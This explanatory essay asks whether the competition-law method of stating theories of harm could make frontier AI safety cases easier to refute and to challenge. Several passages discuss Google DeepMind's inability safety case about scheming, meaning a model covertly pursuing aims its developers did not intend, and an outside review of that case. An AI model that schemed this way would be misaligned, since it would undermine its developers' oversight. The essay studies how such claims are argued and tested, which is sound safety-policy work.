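# Theories of harm from competition law as a structure for frontier AI safety cases

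## What are theories of harm, safety cases and threat models?

A theory of harm is an account of how a merger or business practice would damage competition. Competition authorities, the public bodies that can block mergers and fine companies for abusing market power, build their cases around a theory of harm and check it against the evidence. Developers of the most capable AI systems also have to reason about damage that has not happened yet, and they mostly use safety cases and threat models to do so. A safety case is a developer's argument that a system is safe enough to use. A threat model is a description of who or what could do damage with the system, and how.

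Theories of harm, safety cases and threat models all make predictions that nobody wants to test by waiting to see whether they come true. The question is whether a claim about AI risk would be easier to refute, and easier for people outside the company to challenge, if its author wrote it the way a competition authority writes a theory of harm. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the whole method to AI safety, so the comparison has to draw on the separate literatures on competition law and AI safety.

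*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced systems of the day. Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude models are typical examples. As the most advanced systems improve, a model can stop meeting this definition while millions of people are still using it.

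### Theories of harm

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers. Its *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026) define a theory of harm as a "hypothesis about how the process of rivalry could be harmed" by a merger. Rivalry here means firms trying to win customers over time by offering them a better deal. The CMA may pursue several theories of harm in one case and may revise them as it learns more. *The Evolution of Theories of Harm in EU Merger Control* (Duso, Bernhardt and Piechucka, 2024) traces the central role of clearly stated theories of harm in European merger control to a 2004 reform. The reform shifted attention from whether a merger created a dominant firm to how the merger would affect competition.

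The theory of harm for the proposed merger of Sainsbury's and Asda was roughly that a single owner would have less reason to keep prices down. A shopper who finds Sainsbury's expensive can go to Asda, and the fear of losing her helps hold down prices at both. Under one owner, much of that fear would go, because a sale lost at one chain may well go to the other. The CMA blocked the merger in April 2019, having concluded that shoppers would face higher prices in stores and online, poorer quality and less choice, and that motorists would pay more at over 125 locations where the chains' petrol stations were close together. The panel that decided the case also considered that Aldi and Lidl were putting more pressure on the big chains, that new competitors might appear online, and that the companies had said they would cut some prices, but it still found price rises more likely than price cuts.

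A prediction that a merger will lead to higher prices needs a baseline, and last year's prices are not necessarily the right one. The CMA compares the prospects for competition if the merger goes ahead with the prospects if it does not, and calls the situation without the merger the counterfactual. The counterfactual can differ from today's market. For example, if one of the merging firms would have closed anyway, and no buyer less harmful to competition would have taken it over, the CMA will not find that the merger lessened competition, even though a competitor disappears.

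AI developers make the same kind of comparison. The misuse thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, refer to harm beyond a baseline without generative AI. When Google judges whether its safeguards are good enough, though, it may also consider what other companies' public models can already do. This different counterfactual can give a different answer. If a capable and poorly guarded rival model is already on the market, another release may add very little harm compared with the current world, but a good deal compared with a world without such models.

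### Safety cases and threat models

Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The developer has to explain why the test results, taken together, mean that the remaining risk is acceptable, so a set of results or a checklist of good practice is not a safety case on its own.

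In 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by an outside team that examined the case, describes an argument with two branches. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (a working grasp of the setting it runs in) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short of what would be needed, judging by its results on proxy tasks. This is an inability argument, meaning that if both branches hold, the model is not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming even if it tried.

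A threat model involves a much weaker claim. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers list the ways an attacker could get into a system. Feakins and colleagues liken a threat model to what safety engineers call a hazardous event, meaning an event that can cause harm. The work behind Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) included a threat model for cyber attacks. Google's staff took more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous fifteen years and broke each into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. One or two specialists per attack helped them estimate what each stage had cost, and Google added its own estimate of how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. In this threat model, AI leads to harm by lowering the price of attacks that used to take a lot of expensive skill. One or two specialists per attack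 is a weak basis for the cost estimates, but the stages are specific enough to debate.

Google uses threat models to decide when a safety case is needed. It looks for the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, and sets its "critical capability levels" at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google's assessment of the remaining risk has to include a safety case. A path nobody thought of has no threshold, so no safety case has to address it.

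### Who has to prove what

An authority uses a theory of harm to assert damage, a developer uses a safety case to assert safety, and someone who writes a threat model asserts only that a route to harm exists. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor. If tests of a new model left it unclear whether it could help an untrained person make a pathogen, an authority could not prove harm and a developer could not prove safety. The threat model would still stand, because it doesn't include a claim about how likely the route is.

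The *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on the Standard and Burden of Proof* (2025), which covers a discussion among competition authorities at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines two legal terms. The burden of proof is the duty to establish the facts, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence falls short. The standard of proof is the level of certainty that the evidence has to reach.

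In the supermarket case, the CMA had to establish that the merger would substantially lessen competition. If merging companies argue that a firm would have closed anyway, the CMA accepts this in the first stage of an investigation only on compelling evidence. People outside the authority can also put forward a theory of harm. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Theories of harm in competition law cases* is a guide for people who suspect a breach of EU competition law and may want to take it to an authority or a court. The Fund warns that they will probably have to explain a theory of harm, and that a general complaint that competition has suffered will not be enough.

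Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer instead. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe unless its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Google follows a version of this rule. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards. At first, Google could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After further analysis, Google concluded that the model was below that level.

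However, a burden of proof constrains an organisation less when that organisation also decides whether it has met the burden. Under Google's framework, the company's own governance bodies determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The CMA also both investigates and decides, but independent panel members make the decision in its in-depth inquiries, and companies that lose can appeal to a tribunal.

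The CMA uses two standards of proof when it reviews a merger. In the first phase it asks whether there is a "realistic prospect" that the merger will substantially lessen competition. The likelihood can be well under 50%, as long as it is more than fanciful. In the second phase it applies the "balance of probabilities", which means asking whether a substantial lessening of competition is more likely than not. The standard applies to the overall conclusion, so the CMA need not meet it at each step of the reasoning. The OECD notes that too high a standard lets harmful conduct through, while too low a standard catches harmless conduct.

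In AI, a limit on risk is easily confused with a standard of proof. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which the developer must show that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. That figure states how much risk is tolerable, though it could be mistaken for a very demanding standard of proof. The standard of proof is how sure anyone must be that the system stays within the limit. A developer could be 55% or 99% sure, and a decision-maker would presumably want to know which.

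### Falsifiable and contestable

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. It is contestable if an outsider can use that observation to challenge it, which requires access to the relevant information, standing to object, and a forum where the objection must be heard. Both properties expose a claim to criticism, but a claim can easily be falsifiable without being contestable.

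A claim can be falsifiable even if outsiders have no way to check it. Suppose a company announces that its new model scored below 20% on a private test of laboratory skills. A score of 30% would refute the claim, but nobody else can find out the score if the company keeps the questions, the answers and the model to itself. Published risk assessments can also withhold material from outsiders. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which assesses catastrophic risk from the company's own systems, has an appendix that is redacted in full. Anthropic did give non-public material to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, so that it could review the report's argument that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research and development is very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the report does not adequately support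 this conclusion. That is a criticism of the argument and does not show that the risk is higher. METR could use the fuller material in its review only because Anthropic had chosen to share it.

Google DeepMind's scheming case has nearly the opposite problem. The company published the argument and released its tests, so outsiders could examine them. Six reviewers did so for about a day a week each over three months, with little contact with the company. But the main claim is that the model cannot cause "severe harm", and the published case doesn't define severe harm. The reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

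The reviewers then looked for cases of severe harm without exceptional stealth. One was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Another was the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after it installed faulty code that sent out millions of orders within 45 minutes. That loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold, so whether it counts against the claim depends on how severe harm is defined, and the developer never defined it. A defender could also answer that both events were accidents, whereas the safety case is about deliberate sabotage. The narrower claims lower down in the case, about how Gemini 2.5 Pro performs on particular tests, are stronger on both points. The reviewers recommend that the developer explain what observed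 behaviour would invalidate the case as a whole.

The supermarket theory did reasonably well on both. It contained a definite prediction about prices and service. The CMA published its provisional findings in February 2019 and took responses from the companies and others before it decided. But because the CMA blocked the merger, nobody can observe what the combined chain would have charged, so any evidence against the theory had to be available beforehand, such as signs that Aldi and Lidl would keep prices down whoever owned Asda.

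## How does a competition authority build and test a theory of harm?

A competition authority first learns how the firms in a market compete, then works out what a merger would change. It sets out a theory of harm, which explains how that change could cause damage, then identifies what else would have to be true for the damage to occur and checks whether it is. Many theories fail this check, often because of simple evidence. The authority revises or drops others as it learns more.

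Authorities differ slightly over when an idea becomes a theory of harm. The CMA uses the term for a hypothesis from the start, so an investigation can open with several theories of harm and end with none. The European Commission, which reviews mergers with an EU-wide dimension, uses the term later. The April 2026 draft of its *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* calls for a theory of harm once the Commission considers that a merger would damage competition. The Commission then has to explain, with evidence, how the merger would weaken the competitive pressure on firms, so that they could profitably raise prices or offer less output, quality, choice or innovation. The definition includes profitability as a test because a firm that could harm its customers only at its own expense would have little reason to do it.

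The Commission adopted the final guidelines in December 2026. They apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

The economists Hans Zenger and Mike Walker set four requirements for a good theory of harm in *Theories of Harm in European Competition Law* (2012). The theory should explain how competition, and ultimately consumers, would end up worse off than in a properly chosen counterfactual. It should also be logically consistent, fit the incentives of the firms involved, and fit the evidence, or at least not conflict with it.

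A vague theory meets the last requirement too easily. If an authority says only that a merger may somehow weaken competition, hardly any finding could conflict with that. Much of the method therefore involves getting the authority to commit to specific claims that evidence could contradict.

### How firms compete

The International Competition Network's *The Role of Economists and Economic Evidence in Merger Analysis* (2013) is a handbook chapter that competition authorities wrote for one another. It suggests questions for the first days of an investigation. What would customers buy instead of the merging firms' products? Do sellers post prices, negotiate them or bid in auctions? How hard is it for new firms to enter or existing ones to expand? Are the customers large and well informed?

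The answers affect which theories are worth testing. If two cement makers merge, and their cement is much the same as everyone else's, the authority will want to know whether the other makers have spare capacity. If they do, a builder facing a higher price can buy from them. If two video game studios merge, spare capacity matters much less, and the authority would want to know how many players regard one studio's games as a replacement for the other's.

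The CMA's main theories of harm fall into three groups: lost rivalry, coordination and foreclosure. In the simplest, lost rivalry, the merged firm can raise prices or let quality slip without cooperation from its remaining rivals. The main theory in the Sainsbury's and Asda case was of this kind. Lost rivalry also covers firms that would have become competitors.

Coordination means the remaining firms compete less hard with each other, with or without an explicit agreement. The CMA asks whether the firms could reach an understanding and notice if someone broke it, whether each of them would gain by sticking to it, and whether outsiders could undermine it. Coordination is generally easier with fewer firms. In the supermarket case, the CMA also found that the merger would make it more likely than not that the chains would coordinate their delivery prices for online groceries.

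In the first phase of its review of a merger between Yorkshire Purchasing Organisation and Findel Education, the CMA found few outside constraints that could upset coordination. In the second phase, it provisionally concluded that the firms were unlikely to stick to an understanding among themselves. A coordination theory fails if any one of its conditions fails, so the CMA did not need to decide whether outsiders could have undermined such an understanding.

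Foreclosure means shutting out rivals, wholly or partly. It is the usual concern when the merging firms operate in related markets but do not compete directly. A firm that supplies something its rivals need could refuse to sell it to them or charge them more, and a firm that buys from its rivals could stop buying from them. A firm with two products that customers tend to want together could also link their sales, making it harder for a rival that sells only one to compete.

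The European draft has a longer list. It separately covers lost competition in investment and innovation, firms that might have become competitors, and mergers that entrench a dominant firm. The law firm Slaughter and May's *New EC merger guidelines* points out that the draft is arranged by theory of harm, whereas the Commission's older guidelines were arranged by type of merger. This makes some sense, since the same merger can do damage in several ways and each needs different evidence.

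The mix of theories has changed a good deal over time. Duso and colleagues searched the text of 2,953 European merger decisions from 1995 to 2022 for terms associated with each theory. Foreclosure became a standard topic in in-depth investigations, particularly after the Commission issued guidelines on it in 2008, and theories about innovation and digital markets became more common from the mid-2010s. These word counts only show what the Commission discussed, and it may discuss a theory at length in order to reject it.

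### What would happen without the merger

When the CMA describes the counterfactual, it usually says only whether competition between the firms would be stronger, weaker or about the same as now without the merger. When Rentokil Initial bought Cannon Hygiene, the CMA thought that someone else would have bought Cannon if Rentokil had not. It did not try to work out who, because a sale to any of the other bidders would have left competition as it was before the merger.

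Sometimes the market would likely have become quite different without the merger. When PayPal bought the payments company iZettle, the CMA concluded that PayPal would otherwise have tried to improve its own offline payment services. It based this conclusion partly on PayPal's incentives, looking at how much these services mattered to customers, how much PayPal expected to gain by selling them alongside its other products, and what resources it had to develop them. On this view, the merger removed a competitor that was about to get stronger, and the CMA could not have seen this by using the previous year's market as the comparison.

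The CMA's choice of counterfactual also depends on the phase of the investigation. If several alternatives are realistic in the first phase, the CMA uses the one in which the merging firms compete hardest with each other and outside rivals put the least pressure on them. This makes the merger look as harmful as it realistically could, which suits a phase meant to catch any merger that deserves a closer look. In the second phase, the CMA uses the most likely alternative. A theory of harm can therefore pass the first phase and fail the second even without new evidence about what the merged firm would do.

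The counterfactual can include only events that would have happened without the merger, so it excludes any store closures the new owner plans because of the merger. The CMA also will not use a counterfactual in which firms break competition law, so merging firms cannot defend a price rise by arguing that they would otherwise have formed a cartel.

### What the theory predicts

Once an authority has a mechanism and a counterfactual, it can work out what it should find if the theory is right. The International Competition Network advises investigators to identify the necessary conditions for each theory, meaning the facts without which there would be no significant harm. Investigators then turn each condition into an empirical question and choose an analysis that can answer it.

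Suppose the theory is that two makers of running shoes will raise prices after they merge, because many of their customers see the two brands as each other's closest substitute. Investigators can test this by estimating the diversion ratio, which is the share of customers leaving one brand who go to a particular rival. The firms may already have records that help with the estimate. If only a few of the runners who leave one brand choose the other, the theory is seriously weakened. Investigators may not even need the ratio, since it could be enough to end the inquiry if customers say that they regard the two brands as part of a large group of similar shoes.

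Looking for this sort of fact early is good practice, because low market shares, many close substitutes or easy entry can each rule out a theory before anyone has built a statistical model. That spares both the authority and the firms a lot of work. If the authority needs a model, the handbook recommends one that can explain past events in the market as well as predict the merger's effects. Earlier mergers, or the arrival or departure of a competitor, can provide natural experiments. If the price of running shoes fell in every town where a third brand opened a shop, it would be hard to maintain that the brands do not compete.

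The CMA has no fixed list of evidence and does not rank statistics above documents. It considers why a document exists. If an internal report supports the merging firms' case, the CMA is likely to trust it more if the firms produced it before they were thinking about the merger. If the merger has already gone through, the CMA may give no weight to stable prices, because the new owner has a reason to wait until the investigation is over before raising them.

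These precautions are sensible, but they also make some theories harder to refute. A document in which managers plan to raise prices supports a theory of harm, but the lack of one may not count against it, because the firms may rarely write such plans down or may routinely delete their files. Similarly, a company that has decided to enter a market by acquisition may have stopped planning to enter by itself, so the CMA may still conclude, given enough other evidence of its ability and incentive, that it would have done so. Documents can still count heavily against a theory. If years of sales reports showed that two firms hardly ever competed for the same customer, it would be hard to argue that their merger removed much rivalry.

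A theory of harm can be specific about how the damage would happen and rather vague about its size. The CMA need not forecast a particular price rise, and it does not normally estimate how much customers would lose. Under the European draft, the Commission similarly does not have to demonstrate or quantify harm to consumers in every case. In practice, a theory is more likely to be refuted because one of the conditions it depends on does not hold than because it predicted the wrong amount of harm.

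Authorities are supposed to learn by revising their theories during an investigation, but an authority could protect a bad theory by replacing every failed condition with a new one. A revision is more convincing when it gives investigators something new to test. If they found that few runners switch between the two shoe brands, the authority might suggest instead that one company was about to launch a shoe aimed at the other's customers. That is a different theory, which investigators could test by looking for designs, budgets and launch dates.

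### Ability, incentive and effect

Authorities use an unusually explicit test for foreclosure theories. Suppose a toy maker merges with a toy shop, and the theory is that it will then stop supplying a rival shop. Both the CMA and the Commission would ask whether the merged firm could hurt the rival by cutting off supply, whether it would gain from doing so, and whether competition would suffer as a result. The theory holds only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Authorities often consider the questions together because the same fact can bear on more than one.

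The toy maker will do the rival shop little harm by stopping deliveries if the shop can fill its shelves with equally popular toys from other makers. To test ability, the CMA therefore looks at the supplier's market power and at how important its product is to competition among the firms that buy it. A product can be important even if it makes up a small part of a rival's costs, as when a cheap component determines how well an expensive machine works.

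The European Commission also asks whether rivals could respond effectively and in time. They might redesign their products to avoid the missing input, or help a new supplier start up. The rival toy shop might sponsor a small toy maker, but this would help little if the new toys arrived two years after its customers had left.

Besides refusing to supply the rival, which is the most obvious method, the merged firm might charge it more, deliver late, or keep the best new toys for its own shop. The Commission's draft applies the counterfactual to the last of these. Withholding an improvement counts as making rivals' access worse if they could reasonably have expected to get it on equal terms without the merger, even if they still receive everything they received before.

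Merging firms often have, or can offer, a contract that obliges the merged firm to keep supplying its rivals. Neither authority is likely to rely much on such a contract, since contracts expire, can be renegotiated and may leave gaps. According to the draft, an effective contract would have to cover unambiguously every practically relevant way of shutting a rival out. The rival would have to be able to notice a breach and prove it in court, and the court would need the power to remedy it soon enough. A promise to "continue supplying toys" would probably fail the first requirement, because the toy maker could keep it and still deliver the Christmas stock in January.

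A firm that can shut out a rival may have no reason to do so. If the merged firm refuses to supply the rival shop, it loses the profit on those sales and recovers it only if enough of the rival's customers come to its own shop. To assess the incentive, authorities compare the profit margins on the two kinds of sale and consider how closely the shops compete. They also look at internal documents and past behaviour. If the toy maker's board papers describe cutting off the rival as strategically useful, the CMA may not need to infer the incentive from financial data.

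The merged firm might argue that it would not risk its reputation. The Commission gives that argument little weight without verifiable evidence, partly because a firm can often target a few rivals in ways that are hard to detect. The firm might also argue that shutting out rivals would be illegal. The Commission then considers how clearly the law forbids the conduct, how likely anyone is to detect it, and what the penalties would be. When it reviewed a merger of the energy companies E.ON and MOL, it gave weight to a statement by the Hungarian gas regulator. The regulator had the power to stop discrimination in a number of settings, but said it would not be able to get adequate information about the companies' conduct.

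The third question is about the effect on customers. If shoppers have several other good toy shops, the decline of one may hurt its owner but barely affect the prices they pay. If the rival was the merged firm's only serious competitor in town, harming it very likely harms competition too. This may happen even if the rival stays open, if higher costs stop it from undercutting the merged firm.

### The arithmetic of foreclosure

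An authority can put numbers on the incentive question. In this invented example, the toy maker sells the rival shop 1,000 copies of a toy at a profit of £10 each, so it loses £10,000 if it stops. Each customer who buys the toy at the merged firm's own shop instead brings in £25 of profit, £10 from making the toy and £15 from selling it. If each customer buys one toy, the merged firm breaks even when 400 of them move, so foreclosure is profitable only if more than 40% of the customers move to its own shop.

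If a survey finds that 15% of the customers would move, the merged firm would gain £3,750 and lose £10,000. The theory that it will stop supplying the rival then fails at the incentive step, even if the firm is able to stop. If the survey finds that 60% would move, the firm would gain £15,000, which is £5,000 more than it would lose. The theory then passes the incentive step, but the authority still has to show that competition would suffer.

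The European draft breaks the share of customers who move into two parts. The departure rate is the share of the rival's customers who leave it because of the foreclosure, and the diversion ratio here is the share of those who go to the merged firm. Foreclosure pays when

departure rate × diversion ratio > profit lost per sale ÷ profit gained per sale.

The right-hand side is £10 divided by £25, or 40%. A result of 15% could mean that 60% of customers would leave the rival and a quarter of those would come to the merged firm. It could also mean that only 15% would leave and all of them would come to the merged firm. The rival would then keep most of the toy's customers, presumably because they are happy to buy something else there.

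The calculation makes disagreements easier to locate. The merging firms might accept the survey but dispute the £25, since a customer who comes for one toy may return for years. If each new customer were worth £70 instead, the break-even point would fall to about 14%, and the 15% survey result would no longer be enough to reject the theory. Both sides would then have to argue about how often customers come back, which they can investigate.

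The 15% result also leaves open a milder theory. Suppose the toy maker keeps supplying the rival but raises its price by £1, and the rival loses 100 customers after passing on the increase. The toy maker now earns £11 on each of the 900 toys it sells to the rival, or £9,900 in total. Before the merger, the price rise would have cost the toy maker £100, so it had no reason to raise the price. After the merger, if a quarter of the 100 departing customers come to its own shop, they add £625, bringing the total to £10,525, which is £525 more than before the price rise. The smaller price rise is therefore profitable at the same diversion ratio that made a complete refusal unprofitable, and an authority that tested only the refusal would have missed this.

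A harder problem is that a firm may accept a loss today to weaken a rival later. The European Commission says in its draft that long-term incentives can matter even when current departure rates, diversion ratios and margins do not show foreclosure to be profitable. It has in mind markets where a firm needs a minimum number of customers or amount of data to survive, and where success tends to reinforce itself. This is a real possibility that a calculation based on this year's sales would not detect. But an authority could also use long-term incentives to defend any theory that had failed that calculation. To be falsifiable, a theory based on long-term incentives needs its own predictions, such as how many customers the rival must keep to stay in business and how soon it would fall below that number.

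### Microsoft and Activision

A calculation of this kind changed the CMA's mind about Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard, the publisher of the Call of Duty games. Microsoft makes the Xbox console, whose main competitor is Sony's PlayStation. One theory was that Microsoft would keep Call of Duty off PlayStation, or offer a worse version there, to draw players to Xbox. Another was that Microsoft might withhold Activision's games from rival cloud gaming services, which let players stream games over the internet instead of running them on their own machines.

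In February 2023 the CMA provisionally found that the merger would harm competition in both ways. Its calculations suggested that withholding Call of Duty from PlayStation would be profitable in most scenarios. It then received better data on what Call of Duty players bought, which indicated that Microsoft would lose far more from the missing PlayStation sales than it would gain from players who switched. The CMA dropped the console theory in March because Microsoft would have been able to withhold the game but appeared to have no incentive to do so.

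The CMA upheld the cloud gaming theory and blocked the merger because of it in April 2023. Cloud gaming was a young market, so existing sales were a poor guide to how much Microsoft could gain from a strong position in it. The CMA cleared a revised deal in October, after Microsoft agreed that another publisher, Ubisoft, would get the streaming rights to Activision's games outside the European Economic Area.

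The console theory was falsifiable in practice, since new data led the authority that had proposed it to drop it within about six weeks. The reversal also shows how much a foreclosure calculation can depend on its inputs. Data that could refute the cloud theory would have been harder to find, because that theory was about a market that had yet to develop. The cloud theory could still be right, but its survival is weaker evidence for it than if it had passed a comparable test.

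### Does the theory come before the law?

People sometimes describe the method as starting with the harm and looking for a legal basis afterwards. The Economic Advisory Group for Competition Policy, which advised the Commission, recommended something close to this in 2005 for abuse-of-dominance cases. Lawyers had tended to classify a practice by its form, such as a rebate or a refusal to supply, and then apply the rule for that form. The group wanted the Commission to begin with a consistent and verifiable account of the harm to competition. It argued that different practices can have the same effect, and that one practice can help consumers in one market and hurt them in another.

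The description fits merger control poorly, because the law fixes the question before anyone has a theory. The CMA has to decide whether a merger has led or may be expected to lead to a substantial lessening of competition, and it uses a theory of harm to answer that question. If a merger would close a town's largest employer without reducing competition, the CMA could not use a theory about the lost jobs to block it, however well the evidence supported that theory.

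Europe's 2004 merger reform is an example of the law shaping theories of harm. Duso and colleagues explain that under the old dominance test, much of the economic work went into defining the market and calculating market shares. Under the new test, the Commission had a greater need to explain how a merger would cause harm.

Some definitions of a theory of harm include the legal test. The Digital Freedom Fund describes a theory of harm as an explanation of why conduct breaches competition law, with reference to the relevant legal tests. The tests matter, it says, because plenty of conduct harms competition in some way without being illegal. A doctoral thesis from the University of Groningen, *Theories of harm on abuse of dominance*, similarly defines a theory of harm as a narrative that shows a practice to be anticompetitive "within the scope of competition law".

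Even in cases about abuse of dominance, the Commission has moved somewhat away from the advisers' approach. It has adopted new guidelines on how dominant firms may unlawfully exclude rivals. The law firm White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* reports that the final version is milder than the 2024 draft but still departs from the more economic approach of 2008. *The EU's New Roadmap for Exclusionary Abuses*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says that the guidelines apply specific frameworks to certain kinds of conduct and move away from lengthy assessments of effects. Under such rules, the Commission would have to classify the conduct before it knew how much it needed to prove about the harm.

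The legal test, rather than the theory of harm, determines what counts as harm before the investigation begins, so neither the authority nor the merging firms can change the definition when the evidence goes against them. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming had no equivalent test and left severe harm undefined.

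## How are theories of harm challenged, and how well do they hold up?

A firm can contest a theory of harm only after the authority has shown it the theory in writing. The European Commission does this in a statement of objections, which sets out its provisional case. The firm can then inspect the Commission's file, except for material such as other companies' business secrets, reply in writing and ask for a hearing. The Commission may base its final decision only on objections the firm has had a chance to answer. The CMA publishes provisional findings, which it now calls an interim report, and holds a hearing with the merging firms. The firms have no general right to see the CMA's file, but anyone can read and respond to the published version of the report.

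The European Commission (2026) raised a preliminary concern that, after a proposed acquisition, the mining company MMG might divert low-carbon ferronickel away from Europe, which would raise the cost of making stainless steel there. MMG could reply that steelmakers can buy from other suppliers, or that it would lose money by turning European customers away. Replies sometimes work. For example, the CMA dropped its theory of harm about consoles in Microsoft's acquisition of Activision after publishing provisional findings.

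A firm can challenge a competition authority's decision in court. In the EU, the General Court hears the case first, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law. When the European Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its competitor TNT Express in 2013, it relied partly on a statistical model of how the merger would affect prices. The General Court annulled the decision in 2017 because the Commission had changed the model late in the investigation and never shown UPS the final version. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2019. Neither court decided whether the merger would have raised prices, and FedEx had already bought TNT by the time they ruled.

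In the UK, firms appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which reviews the CMA's decisions fairly lightly. According to the CMA, the tribunal asks whether there was a sufficient basis for the CMA's conclusion and will not step in merely because more inquiries would have been desirable. In 2022 the tribunal found that the CMA had wrongly withheld relevant material from Meta while investigating its purchase of Giphy, a library of animated images, but it rejected Meta's challenge to the theory of harm itself. The CMA then reconsidered the case and reached the same result.

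Outsiders can sometimes appeal against a decision to clear a merger. The Commission cleared a merger of Sony's and Bertelsmann's record businesses in 2004, and Impala, an association of independent labels, challenged the decision. As Duso and colleagues recount, the General Court annulled the clearance in 2006 because the Commission had not properly assessed how the merger would affect the market for recorded music. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2008. It also held that the Commission must approve or prohibit a merger according to the outcome it considers most likely, so the law does not presume a merger is harmless.

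### Who proves harm and who proves benefit

The European Commission has to prove that a merger would damage competition, and the merging firms have to prove any gains that would offset the damage. In its April 2026 draft guidelines, the Commission asks firms to present these gains as a "theory of benefit", explaining how the merger would lead to benefits such as lower prices or better products, and why these would make up for the harm on a lasting basis. If two supermarkets claimed that merging would let them buy food more cheaply, they would have to show that the savings were real, that they could not get them without merging, and that shoppers would benefit.

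The draft applies the same standard of evidence to both sides. The firms must prove the benefits, partly because they usually hold the relevant facts. Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness* calls the theory of benefit perhaps the most significant structural change to the guidelines. A theory of benefit turns a general claim that a merger will make a company more efficient into something the Commission can check step by step.

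Firms have rarely met this burden. Analysis Group (2026), a consultancy that advises on such cases, reports that the Commission has never formally cleared a merger solely because of its efficiencies. The Commission has mostly treated these claims as unsubstantiated. When it blocked a merger between the British mobile networks Three and O2 in 2016, it devoted almost 50 pages of its decision to the claimed efficiencies and accepted none of them.

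The gains often have to be large. Suppose the two running-shoe brands from the earlier example each sell a pair for £100 that costs £60 to make, and a fifth of the customers who leave one brand go to the other. After a merger, those customers are no longer lost to the owner, so a price rise costs less than it used to. A fall in production costs works the other way, because each lost sale then gives up more profit. In a standard pricing model, the saving per pair that would exactly cancel the incentive to raise prices is

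profit per pair × diversion ratio ÷ (1 − diversion ratio).

In this example, the required saving is £40 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = £10, or about 17% of the production cost. If two fifths of the departing customers went to the other brand, the saving would have to be nearly £27, or 44% of the cost.

*Assessing EU Merger Control through Compensating Efficiencies* reports estimates of the efficiency gains needed to prevent harm to consumers in 1,014 mergers that the Commission examined between 1990 and 2018, covering 12,325 affected markets. For many of the mergers, the necessary gains seem too large to achieve. VoxEU's *Using compensating efficiencies to assess EU merger policy* adds that the few studies of actual gains have found them to be small or nonexistent. Authorities nevertheless clear most mergers between competitors without conditions, and firms have to prove a benefit only if the authority first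 finds harm. The estimates are evidence that enforcement may be too lenient, but they depend on a model of how firms set prices and don't measure whether prices actually rose.

### How sure the authority has to be

The UK's two standards of proof, a "realistic prospect" of harm in the first phase and more likely than not in the second, apply to the conclusion rather than to each step. This can make a theory with many steps harder for the CMA to establish. Suppose a foreclosure theory has three independent steps (ability, incentive and effect), each 70% likely. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that all three hold is 34%. For the whole theory to be just over 50% likely, each step would have to be about 80% likely.

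In practice the steps are rarely independent, and authorities do not usually assign them probabilities. The example still shows why a firm may be able to defeat a theory of harm by raising moderate doubt about all three steps, without disproving any one of them.

The standard of proof is the same for every kind of theory of harm. The tribunal has told the CMA that theories about future competition need not meet a higher standard than theories about current prices. The Commission agrees but accepts that a more complex merger may require better evidence. A theory with many uncertain steps needs stronger evidence to reach the same level of confidence.

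### The three annulments of 2002

Between June and October 2002, the General Court (then the Court of First Instance) annulled three of the Commission's merger prohibitions. Until then, the EU's courts had mostly deferred to the Commission on economic questions. *Courts as Engines of the 'More Economic Approach'?* (Németh-Trocado, 2025) describes how the judges began to examine the substance of the Commission's economic reasoning.

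Airtours, a British tour operator, had tried to buy its competitor First Choice. The Commission's theory was that the three large operators left after the merger would stop competing hard. The court set conditions much like those the CMA now checks: the operators had to be able to monitor each other, be deterred from abandoning coordination, and be safe from disruption by competitors or customers. It found that the Commission had proved none of them. The operators' market shares had varied a lot in the past, which suggested that they had been competing. The Commission had also underestimated how smaller operators would respond, and had not considered that unpredictable demand for holidays makes coordination hard to sustain. Agence Europe's *Court annuls Commission decision to refuse to authorise Airtours/First Choice merger* (2002) reports, quoting the court's press release, that the Commission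 had failed to show that the three operators would have an incentive to stop competing.

The second case was a merger between Schneider Electric and Legrand, which both made electrical equipment. The Commission had defined the markets as national, but then relied on EU-wide considerations, or on the features of other countries' markets, to show how powerful the merged firm would be. It also left out some of the competitors' sales when it calculated market shares. The theory failed because much of the evidence did not fit the markets it was about. The court accepted that there was a competition problem in France, but it annulled that part of the decision too, because the statement of objections had not set out one of the objections clearly enough for Schneider to answer it.

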